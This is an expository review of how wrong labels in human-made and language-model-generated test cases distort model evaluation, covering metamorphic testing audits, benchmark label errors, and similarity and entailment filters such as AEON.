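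The overlap between model mistakes and wrong labels can matter as much as the number of each. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates best and worst cases for this overlap when language models write the reference labels for diagnostic models. In the sentiment example, with 100 wrong labels and 50 model mistakes, measured accuracy is 85% if none of the mistakes fall on wrongly labeled cases and 95% if all of them do. The model's true accuracy is 95%, so the second score is correct, but all 50 reported failures are false alarms and every real mistake is hidden. A large overlap is plausible when the same model writes the cases and is tested on them, as Hermes 2 was in the work of Cho and colleagues.

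A validator can share the model's mistakes too. If a tester uses the model under test as its own validator and accepts a case only when the model's answer matches the intended label, the test reports no failures. A validator closely related to the tested model would have a weaker effect, but it would still bias a comparison by removing more failures from related models than from others. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises a similar problem with judge models that grade answers, since a correction for the judge's errors may suit one tested model better than another. When those errors are estimated from human labels, correcting for mistakes in the labels requires that people and the judge err independently given the true answer, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026).

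### Label errors in ordinary benchmarks

Test sets that people collected and labelled have the same problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and showed flagged items to five workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. By this standard, at least 2.9% of the labels in IMDB, a set of film reviews, were wrong, as were an estimated 3.9% in a set of Amazon reviews. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, the formula predicts that about 36% of reported failures would be false alarms at the IMDB rate. Across the ten datasets, only 51% of the flagged labels were wrong on average, so a model's disagreement with a label is a reason to check the label but doesn't prove it wrong.

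The formula predicts measured accuracy well on tasks close to entailment. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues studied four datasets used to test whether models can judge if one text is factually consistent with another. They found that between 6% and 21% of the labels in each dataset were wrong, with an average of about 13%. GPT-4 was 73% accurate by the original labels and 83% by the corrected ones. With p = 13% and a = 83%, the formula predicts a measured accuracy of 74%. The corrections may make language models look more accurate than they are, though, because experts reviewed only items where a group of language models disagreed with the original label. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on original labels from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth place out of nine when they used the corrected labels.

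A modest number of wrong labels can reverse a ranking of models. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a much cheaper judge model, on whether answers agreed with the evidence supplied. On 240 of these answers, GPT-6 made 32 errors by the original labels and JEV made 30. A team member then reviewed the disputed items without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. With 28 labels corrected, GPT-6 had 4 errors and JEV had 10. Wrong labels therefore accounted for 28 of GPT-6's 32 reported errors, or 88%, close to the 89% that the formula predicts.

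The formula also predicts that GPT-6 would keep a small lead under the original labels. It didn't, because the two models disagreed on only ten answers and four of those had wrong labels, a far higher share than the 12% in the whole sample. GPT-6 was right on all four. Ten cases are too few to rank the models with confidence, but they show that the overall share of wrong labels can be a poor guide when two models have similar scores.

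Wrong labels can also exaggerate a gap. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on only the ImageNet pictures whose labels they had corrected. Switching from the original labels to the corrected ones moved the large model NASNet from first to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models reproduce systematic labelling errors more closely. Their method of finding errors may also have affected the ranking, because it used ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18, to flag images and propose new labels. On the whole test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.

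Guo found that model rankings were similarly stable on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify correctly. Among the images taken from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label. Yet when Guo rescored the models on images that contained a recognised class, accepting only classes actually present, no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

A strong model's remaining failures can include real mistakes as well as label errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned 15 older benchmarks and tested models available in January 2025. On TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement, flawed items caused 75% of the models' errors. On the cleaned version, 21 of the 24 models still made at least one real mistake.

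## How often people find the labels of generated cases wrong

A developer needs people to read some of the generated cases to find out how many are invalid, and the answer depends on which cases they read. In some published audits, people read only the tests that a model failed and judge whether the model was at fault. In others, people check the generated texts before any model has answered.

### Reading the failures of three models

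Cho and colleagues ran 561,267 tests with 36 metamorphic relations on the older models GPT-4-1106, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The entailment pairs came from SNLI, and the sentiment sentences came from film reviews in SST-2. The other tests covered question answering and relation extraction, which is naming the relation between two things mentioned in a text. In 99,099 tests, or about 18%, the model's outputs violated the metamorphic relation being tested.

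The three authors then drew three of these violations at random from every combination of model, task and relation and divided them among themselves to read. A web page highlighted the differences between the two inputs and between the two outputs. The reader classified each violation as a real fault or as one of six kinds of false report, such as an edit that had changed the text too much or too little, a failure to compare the two outputs properly, or a relation that made no sense for the text. They judged 62% of the sampled violations to be real faults.

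The paper gives the sample size as 967 where it describes the reading and as 937 in its introduction. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the testing tool built for the study, and *From Untestable to Testable* both repeat 937. Either number fits the study's design, which has 108 pairings of a task with a relation. Taking three violations from each of three models for every pairing would give 972, minus a few where a model had fewer than three. The choice of total could change the 62% by about two percentage points at most.

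The sampling method matters more. Rare and common kinds of violation count equally in the sample, so the 62% doesn't describe the reports a developer would face. For example, removing keywords from a text, which should change the answer, led to about 9,000 violations, and the sample contains at most 36 of them. One of the relations that chain known entailments led to at most 15 violations, and the sample could include nine of those.

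If the 62% held for all violations, false reports would make up about 7% of all tests. The share of faulty tests would be higher, because a bad edit causes a report only when the model's two answers break the relation.

According to Cho and colleagues, the share of false reports varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. These rates are rough, since each is based on at most nine violations. The original study names two relevant relations that often exposed failures and seldom caused false reports. One inserts a word into the text, which should not change the answer. The other puts nouns and adjectives in capitals, which should make a sentiment stronger. The readers almost never questioned a relation itself, though some people would dispute that capitals strengthen a sentiment. They marked only one violation as nonsensical, and it came from a relation that changes the tense.

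### False reports in entailment and sentiment tests

Some of the false reports had causes other than wrong labels. In question answering, the tool uses a similarity score from a small language model to decide whether two freely worded answers mean the same thing. This score often failed to match "unknown" with other wordings of the same answer, which accounted for 31% of the false reports on that task. In relation extraction, 24% of the false reports arose because a question had several correct answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I.

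This problem doesn't arise in entailment tests, because the answer is one of three words and the tool only checks whether the words match. Cho and colleagues found no faulty comparisons in entailment and few in sentiment, where the models return a number. Almost all the false reports on entailment therefore came from the edits.

The tool treats two sentiment scores as equal if they differ by no more than 0.1. This tolerance can itself cause false reports, because changing "great" to "superb", for example, may correctly raise the score by more than 0.1 while the label stays positive. This may be one reason the models failed more sentiment tests (25%) than entailment tests (17%).

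A strict false alarm requires the model to be right about both texts. The violations where the model was right about the source input, according to the datasets' own labels, therefore set an upper limit on these false alarms. In the entailment tests, 13% had a violation and a correct answer to the source, and another 6% had a violation and a wrong answer to the source. For sentiment, the figures were 22% and 5%. So the model was wrong about the original text in roughly a third of the entailment violations and a fifth of the sentiment violations, regardless of the quality of the edit.

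### Why faulty edits cause most false reports

Across the four tasks, faulty edits were the most common cause of false reports. A rule such as "replace keywords with unrelated terms" leaves whoever applies it to decide which words are key and which replacements are unrelated, and they can get either wrong. An edit may also change too little when it should change the answer, or too much when it should preserve it. In one of the study's examples, an edit meant to introduce a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile.

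Ordinary code made the edits for 15 of the relations, and Hermes 2 made them for the other 21. Hermes 2 received the same instructions and examples for every task, so its prompt included no warning that small changes matter more in an entailment pair than in a question. Cho and colleagues say that GPT-4 might have made better edits, but limits on how often they could query it made Hermes 2 more practical. LLMorph now lets users choose the model that makes the edits, and by default it uses the model under test.

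Three of the relations applied to all four tasks require a different answer after the edit: removing keywords, replacing words with their opposites, and adding a negation. The models violated them in 39%, 27% and 27% of tests, respectively. Of the 18 relations on the same tasks that require the answer to stay the same, 17 had violation rates between 10% and 23%. Edits that changed too little would produce this pattern, but so would models that overlook negation, and the violation rates alone aren't enough to tell which is the cause.

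For one of those 18 relations, the tool submits the same text again without editing it, and the answers still differed in 10% of tests. Part of the 18% average therefore comes from inconsistent model answers and poor comparisons of free text, not from the edits.

The readers also noticed that models sometimes did suspiciously well on badly damaged texts. The datasets are public, and the models were probably trained on them. A model that recognises the original sentence may repeat the answer it learned, so the same edits might cause more violations on new text.

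### Why running the test again does not help

Language models can answer the same question differently when asked again, so a natural precaution is to repeat failed tests and ignore failures that go away. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times with the same follow-up inputs. Of these failures, 62% occurred in at least six of the ten runs and 28% in all ten.

Among the violations the authors had read, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs. So did 46% of the false reports caused by faulty edits, and a further 16% recurred in nine. A bad edit stays in the text on every run, so a good classifier gives the same correct answer each time and triggers the same false report. False reports caused by poor comparison of outputs mostly disappeared, because the model worded its answer differently on another run. Between 0% and 11% recurred in all ten.

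For entailment, repeating the tests and keeping only the reports that recur can therefore raise the share of false alarms. If 62 of 100 reports are real faults and 38 are false alarms caused by faulty edits, then at the rates above, about 13 real faults and 17 false alarms recur in all ten runs. The share of false alarms rises from 38% to 57%.

The reruns also confirm that the sample is unlike the violations as a whole. Every violation is either a real fault or a false report, so the share of all violations that recur ten times should lie between the shares for those two groups. In the sample, 21% of real faults and 23% of false reports recurred ten times, but 28% of all violations did. The full set must therefore contain a larger share of these recurring failures than the sample does. Some of them could be real faults, but faulty edits are the most likely to recur of the kinds of failure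 identified.

### Whether older methods did better

Cho and colleagues collected the rates of false reports from 15 studies of metamorphic testing for language. Each range below gives the lowest and highest rate in one study.

| Task | False reports among violations |
|---|---|
| Translation (8 studies) | 0–22%, 9–23%, 13–37%, 16–38%, 22–30%, 22–30%, 23–57%, 30–43% |
| Question answering (4 studies) | 0–19%, 0–38%, 2–3%, 7% |
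| Finding names in text (1 study) | 2–20% |
| Working out what pronouns refer to (1 study) | 0% |
| Several tasks (1 study) | 2–8% |

They describe their results as comparable and conclude that testing large language models does not produce substantially more false reports than earlier language testing did. That reading is generous, because their average of 38% is above the highest rate in 11 of the 15 studies. The tasks differ, though, and none of the single-task studies dealt with sentiment or entailment.

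Test sentences produced by attacks on classifiers have been less reliable. A word-substitution attack replaces words in a sentence with near-synonyms, and succeeds when the classifier's answer changes. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined the output of two such attacks. The substitutions often altered the meaning, and 38% of them introduced grammatical errors. The researchers then used surveys of human readers to decide how much more similar the new words and sentences had to be to the originals. With these stricter limits and a stricter grammar check, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, so most of the earlier successes had relied on edits that the new rules excluded.

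When Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark that includes sentiment and entailment, they found that about 90% of the examples produced by existing attack methods either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. They had to filter the examples carefully before using them.

The 90% and 38% figures do not show that rewriting by language models has more than halved the problem. An attack keeps trying edits until the classifier's answer changes, and one of the easiest ways to change an accurate classifier's answer is to change what the sentence means. The search therefore favours edits that make the old label wrong, whereas LLMorph makes its edit without using the model's response. Measuring the effect of the rewriting method would require applying old and new methods to the same sentences, testing the same model and having the same people read the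 results, which none of these studies did. Cho and colleagues say that false reports remain unavoidable even when a language model makes the edits.

### Checking edits before any model answers

People who read only the cases a model failed miss the bad cases it passed. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *FLUKE* by having people check the edited texts first. They asked GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of edit to existing test items, including sentences from SST-2, and kept about 100 edited texts of each kind for each task. A program discarded edits that changed more of the text than expected, and crowd workers then checked the rest in two stages.

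In the first stage, four workers looked at each edit and said whether it followed the instruction and left a fluent, sensible text. The researchers ignored workers who failed control questions and kept an edit if most of the remaining workers approved. The share they kept depended on the kind of edit:

- 93% of rewrites in a casual style
- 86% of edits that added a word or phrase of praise or blame
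- 75% of edits that swapped a word for a synonym, a broader or narrower term, an idiom or an invented word
- 73% of negations
- 50% of edits that replaced a simple word with one built from a prefix or suffix

These figures measure how well GPT-4o followed instructions and are only weak evidence of whether the labels are correct. A clumsy synonym can fail the check even though the review is still positive, and a correct negation that passes can make the old label wrong.

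In the second stage, workers labelled the edited review sentences "positive", "negative" or "neutral" without seeing the original labels. Otmakhova and colleagues discarded the texts judged neutral and compared the other answers with the original labels. The label had changed for 53% of the negated sentences. The researchers give no such figure for the other sentiment edits.

A tester who copied the old label would have mislabelled 53% of these sentences, and one who reversed it would have mislabelled 47%. If one model were truly ten points better than another, the gap would shrink to 0.6 points under the reversed labels, and the better model would score slightly lower than the worse one under the copied labels.

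One reason for the even split is that the edits included five kinds of negation. In the paper's example, "They were afraid of the robots" is changed to "not afraid", "afraid of none of the robots", "seldom afraid", "fearless" and "not unafraid". The double negation in "not unafraid" should leave the meaning roughly the same. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the five kinds. If each made up a fifth of the sentences and no double negation changed a label, the other four kinds would have changed the label in about two-thirds of cases. A rule that reversed the label for those four would then still be wrong about a third of the time.

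The 53% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, because it rests on about 100 sentences. It also depends on what the workers were told to count as negative. For example, they were told to class "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" as negative, because the writer declines to call the film the ultimate one. Someone without that guidance might have chosen "neutral", and the sentence would have dropped out of the count.

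Otmakhova and colleagues then tested models against the corrected labels. Negating a sentence still changed whether GPT-5's answer was correct in 16.7% of cases, the same share as for the older GPT-4o. Negation is therefore hard for the models as well as for the people who label the tests, and a tester who drops negated sentences to avoid wrong labels would also miss many real failures.

### Sentence pairs for bias tests

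*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) checked a different kind of label. It tested sentiment classifiers for social bias with sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "he" and "she", and the classifier should give every version the same sentiment, whatever that sentiment is. Two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, wrote the sentences. A case is invalid if its versions are not a fair comparison. For example, when the researchers asked for sentences about straight people, one model wrote about a cousin who "went straight to the court after school" to play basketball.

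An automatic check removed many of these. The researchers had the language model rewrite each sentence for another group, and a sentence that came back unchanged probably hadn't mentioned a group. They discarded 1,279 cases (17.61%) because the sentences didn't fit the specification or sounded unnatural. Two of the researchers then independently marked each remaining sentence as valid or invalid, and removed 635 more cases.

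The two numbers add up to 1,914, but the paper gives the total number of discarded cases as 2,248 and doesn't account for the other 334. If 1,279 cases are 17.61% of the whole, the models wrote about 7,260 cases, and the researchers discarded about 26% or 31% of them, depending on which total is right.

The manual check also shows how well the automatic filter worked. About 5,980 cases passed the filter, and the authors rejected 635 of them. The filter was therefore right for about 89% of the cases it accepted, or 84% if the missing 334 cases were also manual rejections. Many rejected cases had defects that an automatic comparison of the two versions would miss. In one, the model changed a Christian "Sunday school teacher" to a Muslim "Friday school teacher". The sentence reads well and differs between versions, but the researchers know of no such school.

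### Which step goes wrong

A generated case can fail because the rule is unsuitable, because the edit didn't follow the rule, or because the rule doesn't hold for that particular text. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) measured these three problems separately in *SANE*, but used a language model instead of human readers. Their system writes tests for judge models that score a text for qualities such as toxicity or fluency. In one test, it adds a belittling sentence without swear words to a neutral text, and the toxicity score should not fall by more than a small tolerance.

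Claude Opus 5 proposed 133 pairs of edits and expected results. GPT-5.2 then judged them, answering each question three times, and the majority answer counted.

- The expected result suited what the judge model was supposed to measure in 81% of the proposals.
- For the suitable proposals, Ludwick and Hsiao sampled ten cases each, and the text contained the requested edit in 71% of cases.
- Where the edit was present, the expected result applied to the particular text in 99% of cases.

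Multiplying the three shares gives 57%, the proportion of potential cases that met every condition. An older tool with a fixed set of human-designed edits did slightly better overall, at 61%. Its rules suited the purpose less often (71%), but the generator carried out the edits more reliably (86%).

In both tools, few errors arose once the edit was in place. This agrees with the audit by Cho and colleagues, whose readers attributed errors to the edits far more often than to the relations. The negated reviews are an exception. Workers had approved those edits as correct, yet the label failed to change in almost half of them. This is probably because the toxicity test requires only that a score not fall, whereas the rule that negation reverses sentiment requires a particular new label. GPT-5.2 may also have been too lenient, and Ludwick and Hsiao say that human annotation would give an independent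 estimate of its errors.

The table below separates rates among all generated cases from rates among reported failures. A direct rate of wrong labels is available only for the negated reviews. The 44% from Huang and colleagues would belong in the last column under their own definition of a false alarm.

| Source | What the readers checked | Who judged | Among all generated cases | Among reported failures |
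|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otmakhova and colleagues | Negated film-review sentences | Crowd workers | 53% wrong if the tester copies the label, 47% if the tester reverses it | – |
| Kardkovács and colleagues | Sentence pairs for bias tests | A program, then two authors | 26–31% discarded | – |
| Ludwick and Hsiao | Tests for judge models | GPT-5.2, no people | 43% failed at least one condition | – |
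| Cho and colleagues | Violations on four tasks | Three authors | About 7% false reports, if the sample is typical | 38% false reports |
| Earlier studies that Cho and colleagues collected | Violations, mostly in translation and question answering | Varied | – | 0–57% false reports |
| *Adversarial GLUE* | Successful attacks on classifiers | Human annotators | – | About 90% changed the meaning or misled people |

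## Filters that compare the new sentence with the original

People can read only a sample of the generated cases, so many testers use an automatic validator that compares each follow-up input with its source input. If the two texts seem to mean the same, the validator accepts the case with its old label. This takes little work and needs no answer key. But even a perfect comparison of meaning would reject some valid cases, because a sentence's meaning can change without changing its label.

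### Why opposite sentences get similar scores

Many of these filters use an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter accepts an edit if the cosine exceeds a threshold the tester chose.

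Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "accept" and "reject" occur in much the same contexts. Huang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.846 between BERT's vectors for those two words, and 0.978 between those for "Tom" and "Jack". Replacing "accept" with "reject" can reverse the sentiment of a review, and replacing "Tom" with "Jack" can make an entailment label wrong, since "Tom is asleep" does not entail "Jack is asleep". In a full sentence, the unchanged words raise the similarity further.

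Newer embedding models have the same weakness. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine models scored the negation as more similar to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. With gte-base, the paraphrase scored 0.82 and the negation 0.94, so any threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the negation.

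Cao repeated the comparison on many sentence pairs that people had rated as almost equivalent. On average, eight models put the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation in 77% of cases. Embedding models built on large language models were not reliably better. In a harder test with three candidate paraphrases, where guessing gives 33%, three such models scored 55%, 59% and 82%. Giving more weight to the numbers in the embedding that respond to negation raised the average on the simpler test only from 77% to 82%. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead trains the embedding model further on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

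A filter that compares only the words near the edit can still miss a change in meaning. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested this on news stories with the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model often used in attacks on classifiers at the time. They replaced between one and ten words and compared the text within seven words of each edit. Replacing words with their opposites gave similarity scores about as high as replacing them with synonyms. Even random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, and many attacks set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower.

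Researchers have adjusted some word vectors after training to push opposites apart. In Chiang and Lee's tests, these vectors distinguished synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but they were much worse at detecting synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, such as "urge" in place of "recommend" in "I highly recommend it".

Morris and colleagues used both kinds of comparison when they tightened the rules for attacks in 2020. They used human ratings to set the minimum similarity at 0.90 for the adjusted word vectors and 0.98 for whole sentences. The stricter attack succeeded on 5% to 15% of inputs, depending on the dataset. It succeeded on 23% to 45% without the sentence check and on 53% to 87% without the word check, so the word check filtered out more attacks than the sentence check did. But the word check needs pairs of swapped words to compare, and a language model that rewrites a whole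 sentence doesn't produce them.

A threshold also can't be carried over from one embedding model to another. The score of 0.82 that gte-base gave a good paraphrase would be low for multilingual-e5-small. Nguyen (2026), in *VWEN*, used multilingual-e5-small to prepare training data for a Vietnamese paraphrasing model. Genuine paraphrases in that data scored between 0.95 and 0.99, and the scores could not separate them from near-identical copies.

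### How AEON scores an edit

Huang and colleagues designed AEON in 2022 to stop one changed word from disappearing among many unchanged ones. It gives each test case a score for similarity and another for fluency. The similarity score takes five steps:

1. AEON splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and finds where they differ.
2. BERT supplies a vector for every token, taking its context into account.
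3. At each edited position, AEON takes a patch of five tokens, from two before the edit to two after it, and computes the cosine between the old patch and the new one.
4. It also computes the cosine between the two whole texts.
5. It adds the results with fixed weights.

similarity = 0.1 × lowest patch + 0.2 × average patch + 0.7 × whole text

The patches add context. In one example from the paper, a generator changes "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about an iPhone. The two verbs are synonyms in a legal context, but the neighbouring words show that this question is about a battery. The lowest patch score matters when a generator edits several words, because one bad edit could otherwise be missed among harmless ones. The paper is inconsistent about patch size, since the setting it reports elsewhere would give nine tokens.

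With a single edit, the lowest and average patch scores are the same, so the patch counts for 30% of the total score and the whole text for 70%. For sentiment, AEON accepts scores above 0.87. If the whole texts have a cosine similarity of 0.95, AEON rejects the edit only when the patch score is below about 0.68. One small reversal in a long review could therefore pass.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the method with a review that calls a film "powerful, naturally dramatic". A generator replaces "powerful" with "terrible", and AEON's similarity score is 0.58, so the filter correctly rejects the case. They attribute the rejection to the patch comparison. But if the patch cosine was at least zero, the whole-text cosine was at most 0.83, because a higher value would have raised the total above 0.58. In that case, the whole-text comparison alone would also have rejected the edit at the same threshold.

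AEON's fluency score uses only the new text. AEON hides each token in turn and uses BERT to estimate the probability of that token in the gap. The score is 0.6 times the lowest of these probabilities plus 0.4 times their average, and AEON accepts texts that score above 0.21. If one token's probability is close to zero, the average must be above about 0.53 for the text to be accepted, so a correct sentence with an unusual name could fail.

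Fluency is only indirectly related to whether the label is correct. The "terrible" sentence scored 0.22 and rightly passed, because it is grammatical. In another case, a generator changed "worthy of our respect" to "costly of our respect", which is ungrammatical. Huang and colleagues found that the change also reversed the sentiment and confused readers.

Changes of meaning matter less in some tasks than in others, so Huang and colleagues set a separate similarity threshold for each task. The threshold is lowest for sentiment, at 0.87, followed by 0.90 for entailment and 0.91 for deciding whether two questions are equivalent.

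### What AEON's filter removed

To test AEON, Huang and colleagues ran four older generators on 400 source inputs from each of five datasets. Two contain reviews, two contain entailment pairs (SNLI and MultiNLI), and one contains pairs of questions. The models under test failed 3,262 of the 8,000 resulting cases. The researchers drew 100 of these failures from each dataset and had three workers label each one. They counted a failure as a false alarm if the majority label differed from the intended label, which happened in 44% of the 500 cases.

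That figure is a share of reported failures, not of everything the generators produced. It may also be slightly high because the count leaves out the model's own answer, which for an entailment pair could be a third label that was also wrong.

The paper then says that only 1,435 of the 8,000 cases expose real errors. This is a mistake, because 1,435 is the estimated number of false alarms (44% of 3,262). The estimate for real errors would be about 1,827. Both estimates are rough because the sample weighted every dataset equally, regardless of how many failures each had contributed.

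The workers also rated how closely each new text matched the meaning of the original, and they judged that 71% of the cases failed to preserve it. Only 44% had the wrong label, so at least 27% had changed in meaning but still had the right label. A filter that detected every change of meaning would have thrown those cases away.

After Huang and colleagues applied both of AEON's thresholds, the share of reports that were false alarms fell from 44% to 26.2%. They don't state how many of the 500 cases remained, which makes the improvement hard to judge. The two percentages imply that AEON accepted real errors at about 2.2 times the rate at which it accepted false alarms. It could have kept 252 of the 280 real errors along with 90 false alarms, or only 112 real errors along with 40 false alarms. Both outcomes give about 26%, but the second loses most of the real errors.

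The 26.2% is probably also too favourable. Huang and colleagues found AEON's weights by trying many combinations, and they chose the thresholds to balance correct and incorrect decisions, which requires labelled cases. They don't describe a separate set of cases for this. The filtering test also used 500 reported failures and started from the same 44%, so its cases appear to be the 500 that the workers had labelled. If so, the researchers fitted seven numbers (three weights, three similarity thresholds and one fluency threshold) to the same data they used to measure success. Huang and colleagues have published their code and the raw human ratings, so anyone could repeat the test with half of the cases held back from the fitting.

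AEON works better for sentiment than for entailment. One measure is how often it gives a higher score to a case whose meaning people judged unchanged than to one whose meaning they judged changed. Guessing would score 0.5. AEON scored 0.82 and 0.84 on the two sets of reviews, but 0.70 on SNLI and 0.75 on MultiNLI. SimCSE, an ordinary embedding model, scored 0.75, 0.76, 0.65 and 0.73 on the same datasets. AEON's patches therefore added 0.07 to 0.08 for reviews and 0.02 to 0.05 for entailment pairs.

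Huang and colleagues also used AEON to choose training examples. They generated cases from the film reviews in a training set, kept those that a BERT classifier got wrong, and added some of them to the training data, in amounts from 5% to 25%. When they picked the cases at random, accuracy rose at first and then dropped quickly as they added more. When they picked the cases that AEON ranked highest, the classifier was more accurate at every amount and harder to attack. This supports AEON's ranking on one dataset, but it doesn't test the thresholds, because the researchers took as many of the top cases as they needed.

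### Checking entailment in both directions

An entailment model can compare two texts more directly by checking whether each follows from the other. If both do, they are true in the same situations, so the edit doesn't change an entailment label and almost never changes a sentiment label.

A filter needs to check entailment in both directions. "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak" entails "The acting was superb", so a filter that checked only whether the new sentence follows from the original would accept a new sentence that dropped the criticism. Nguyen's filter for Vietnamese paraphrases rejected 57,116 pairs because the new sentence did not follow from the original, and another 31,307 because the original did not follow from the new sentence.

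Checking both directions also partly protects against entailment models' mistakes with negation. A model that ignores the word "no" will wrongly predict that "No poodle is on the beach" entails "No animal is on the beach", and that the second sentence does not entail the first. Because one of the two scores is still low, the filter correctly rejects the edit even though both predictions are wrong.

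The disadvantage is that an accurate entailment model would also reject safe edits that change the meaning slightly, such as replacing "superb" with "good" in a review. Testers who want to keep these edits need a lenient threshold or a model that is insensitive to small differences.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, a study from August 2026, uses a two-way check of this kind. The researchers tested small classifiers on film reviews from SST-2, news articles from AG News and software issues from GitHub. They masked each word of a text in turn to find the one that most affected the classifier's answer, then deleted that word or had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, weaken it. In other tests, they inserted a misleading word taken from texts the classifier had misclassified. Every new text was supposed to keep its original label.

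A small entailment model then compared the source input x with the follow-up input x′, and the filter used the lower of the two probabilities:

M = min( P(x entails x′), P(x′ entails x) )

The filter accepts a case only if M is above 0.08. It also compares the perplexity of the two texts, which measures how badly a language model predicts them. GPT-2, an old and small model, supplied the predictions. If L is the average loss per token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-2 gave to each token, the condition is:

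L(x′) − L(x) ≤ 0.3

This lets the perplexity rise by up to 35%. Because L is an average, the rule is much stricter for short texts. In a 10-token sentence, a single edited token reaches the limit if its probability falls to a twentieth of its original value and nothing else changes. In a 100-token text, the same fall would change L by only a tenth of the amount allowed.

### Where the threshold of 0.08 comes from

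An entailment probability of 0.08 means that entailment is unlikely according to the model. With three labels, a model with no information would give each one 0.33. Other recent filters set much higher thresholds. Nguyen calibrated the threshold on labelled pairs and required at least 0.80 in both directions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) requires more than 0.75 in both directions and agreement from judge models.

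The explanation-guided study chose its threshold without human labels. It plotted the number of reported failures that would remain at each possible threshold. The number fell steeply between 0 and 0.1 and more slowly after that. Kneedle, a procedure for finding the bend in a curve, placed the bend at 0.08. The study chose its perplexity limit in a similar way.

The bend marks the point past which tightening the threshold removes failures more slowly. It doesn't show whether the failures on either side are real, because the curve includes both real failures and false alarms. The researchers acknowledge that choosing thresholds from observed results may have introduced bias, and they tried to limit it by using the same two thresholds for every model, dataset and kind of edit. They chose the thresholds without human labels, so the later comparison with human readers was a fairer test than AEON's.

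In one of the study's own examples, the generator changed the positive sentence "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The study lists the new sentence as equivalent, with an entailment score of 0.65 and a perplexity shift of 0.25, so it passes both checks. Most readers would call it mixed or negative. If a classifier changed its answer to "negative", the change would be reasonable, but the test would report a failure.

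The low threshold only partly explains the mistake. The score of 0.65 means that the entailment model assigned a probability of at least 65% in each direction, even to the claim that a fresh perspective must be a terrible one. A threshold of 0.75 would have caught the mistake, but it would also have rejected the harmless change from "superb" to "good" in the review about acting and plot, which scored 0.74. A second insertion, in a sentence that calls a film "a masterpiece, despite being a disaster to some", scored 0.78 and would have passed. The label there is probably still correct, because the writer still admires the film.

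### How the filter's decisions compare with human judgments

The researchers then showed 383 pairs of texts to paid workers, who said whether the new text kept the original label and whether it was fluent. The published table compares the workers' majority answers with the filter's decisions. Its headings are swapped against normal use. It lists 66 false positives and 10 false negatives, which would ordinarily mean that the filter accepted 66 invalid cases. Acceptance precision would then be 179 out of 245, or 73%, but the study reports 94.7%. Only the opposite reading gives that figure, and it also fits the researchers' description of the filter as conservative. With the headings corrected, the results for the entailment check are:

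| | Label preserved | Label changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter accepts | 179 | 10 | 189 |
| Filter rejects | 66 | 42 | 108 |
| Total | 245 | 52 | 297 |

Of the 189 cases that the filter accepted, 179 were valid, a precision of 94.7%. Accepting all 297 cases would have given a precision of 82.5%, because 245 of them were valid. The filter accepted 10 of the 52 invalid cases, a false acceptance rate of 19%, and rejected 66 of the 245 valid ones, a false rejection rate of 27%. Of the 108 cases it rejected, 61% were valid.

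Nguyen found a similar problem. Some Vietnamese pairs failed the entailment check in both directions, and Nguyen planned to use them as examples of sentences with different meanings. About half of them had the wrong label, so a language model had to confirm each pair first. In both studies, a rejection was weak evidence that the meaning or label had changed.

Suppose a tester uses the accepted cases on a classifier that is 95% accurate. In 1,000 accepted cases, about 53 have the wrong label and 947 the right one. If the classifier is equally accurate on both groups, it produces 50 false alarms and 47 real failures, so about half of the reported failures are false alarms. Without the filter, that share would be 80%, according to the false-alarm formula. For a classifier that is 99% accurate, false alarms would make up 85% of the reported failures even after filtering.

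These estimates depend heavily on the filter's false acceptance rate, which was measured on only 52 invalid cases, 10 of which the filter accepted. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 32%. For the classifier that is 95% accurate, the share of false alarms would then be between about 38% and 64%.

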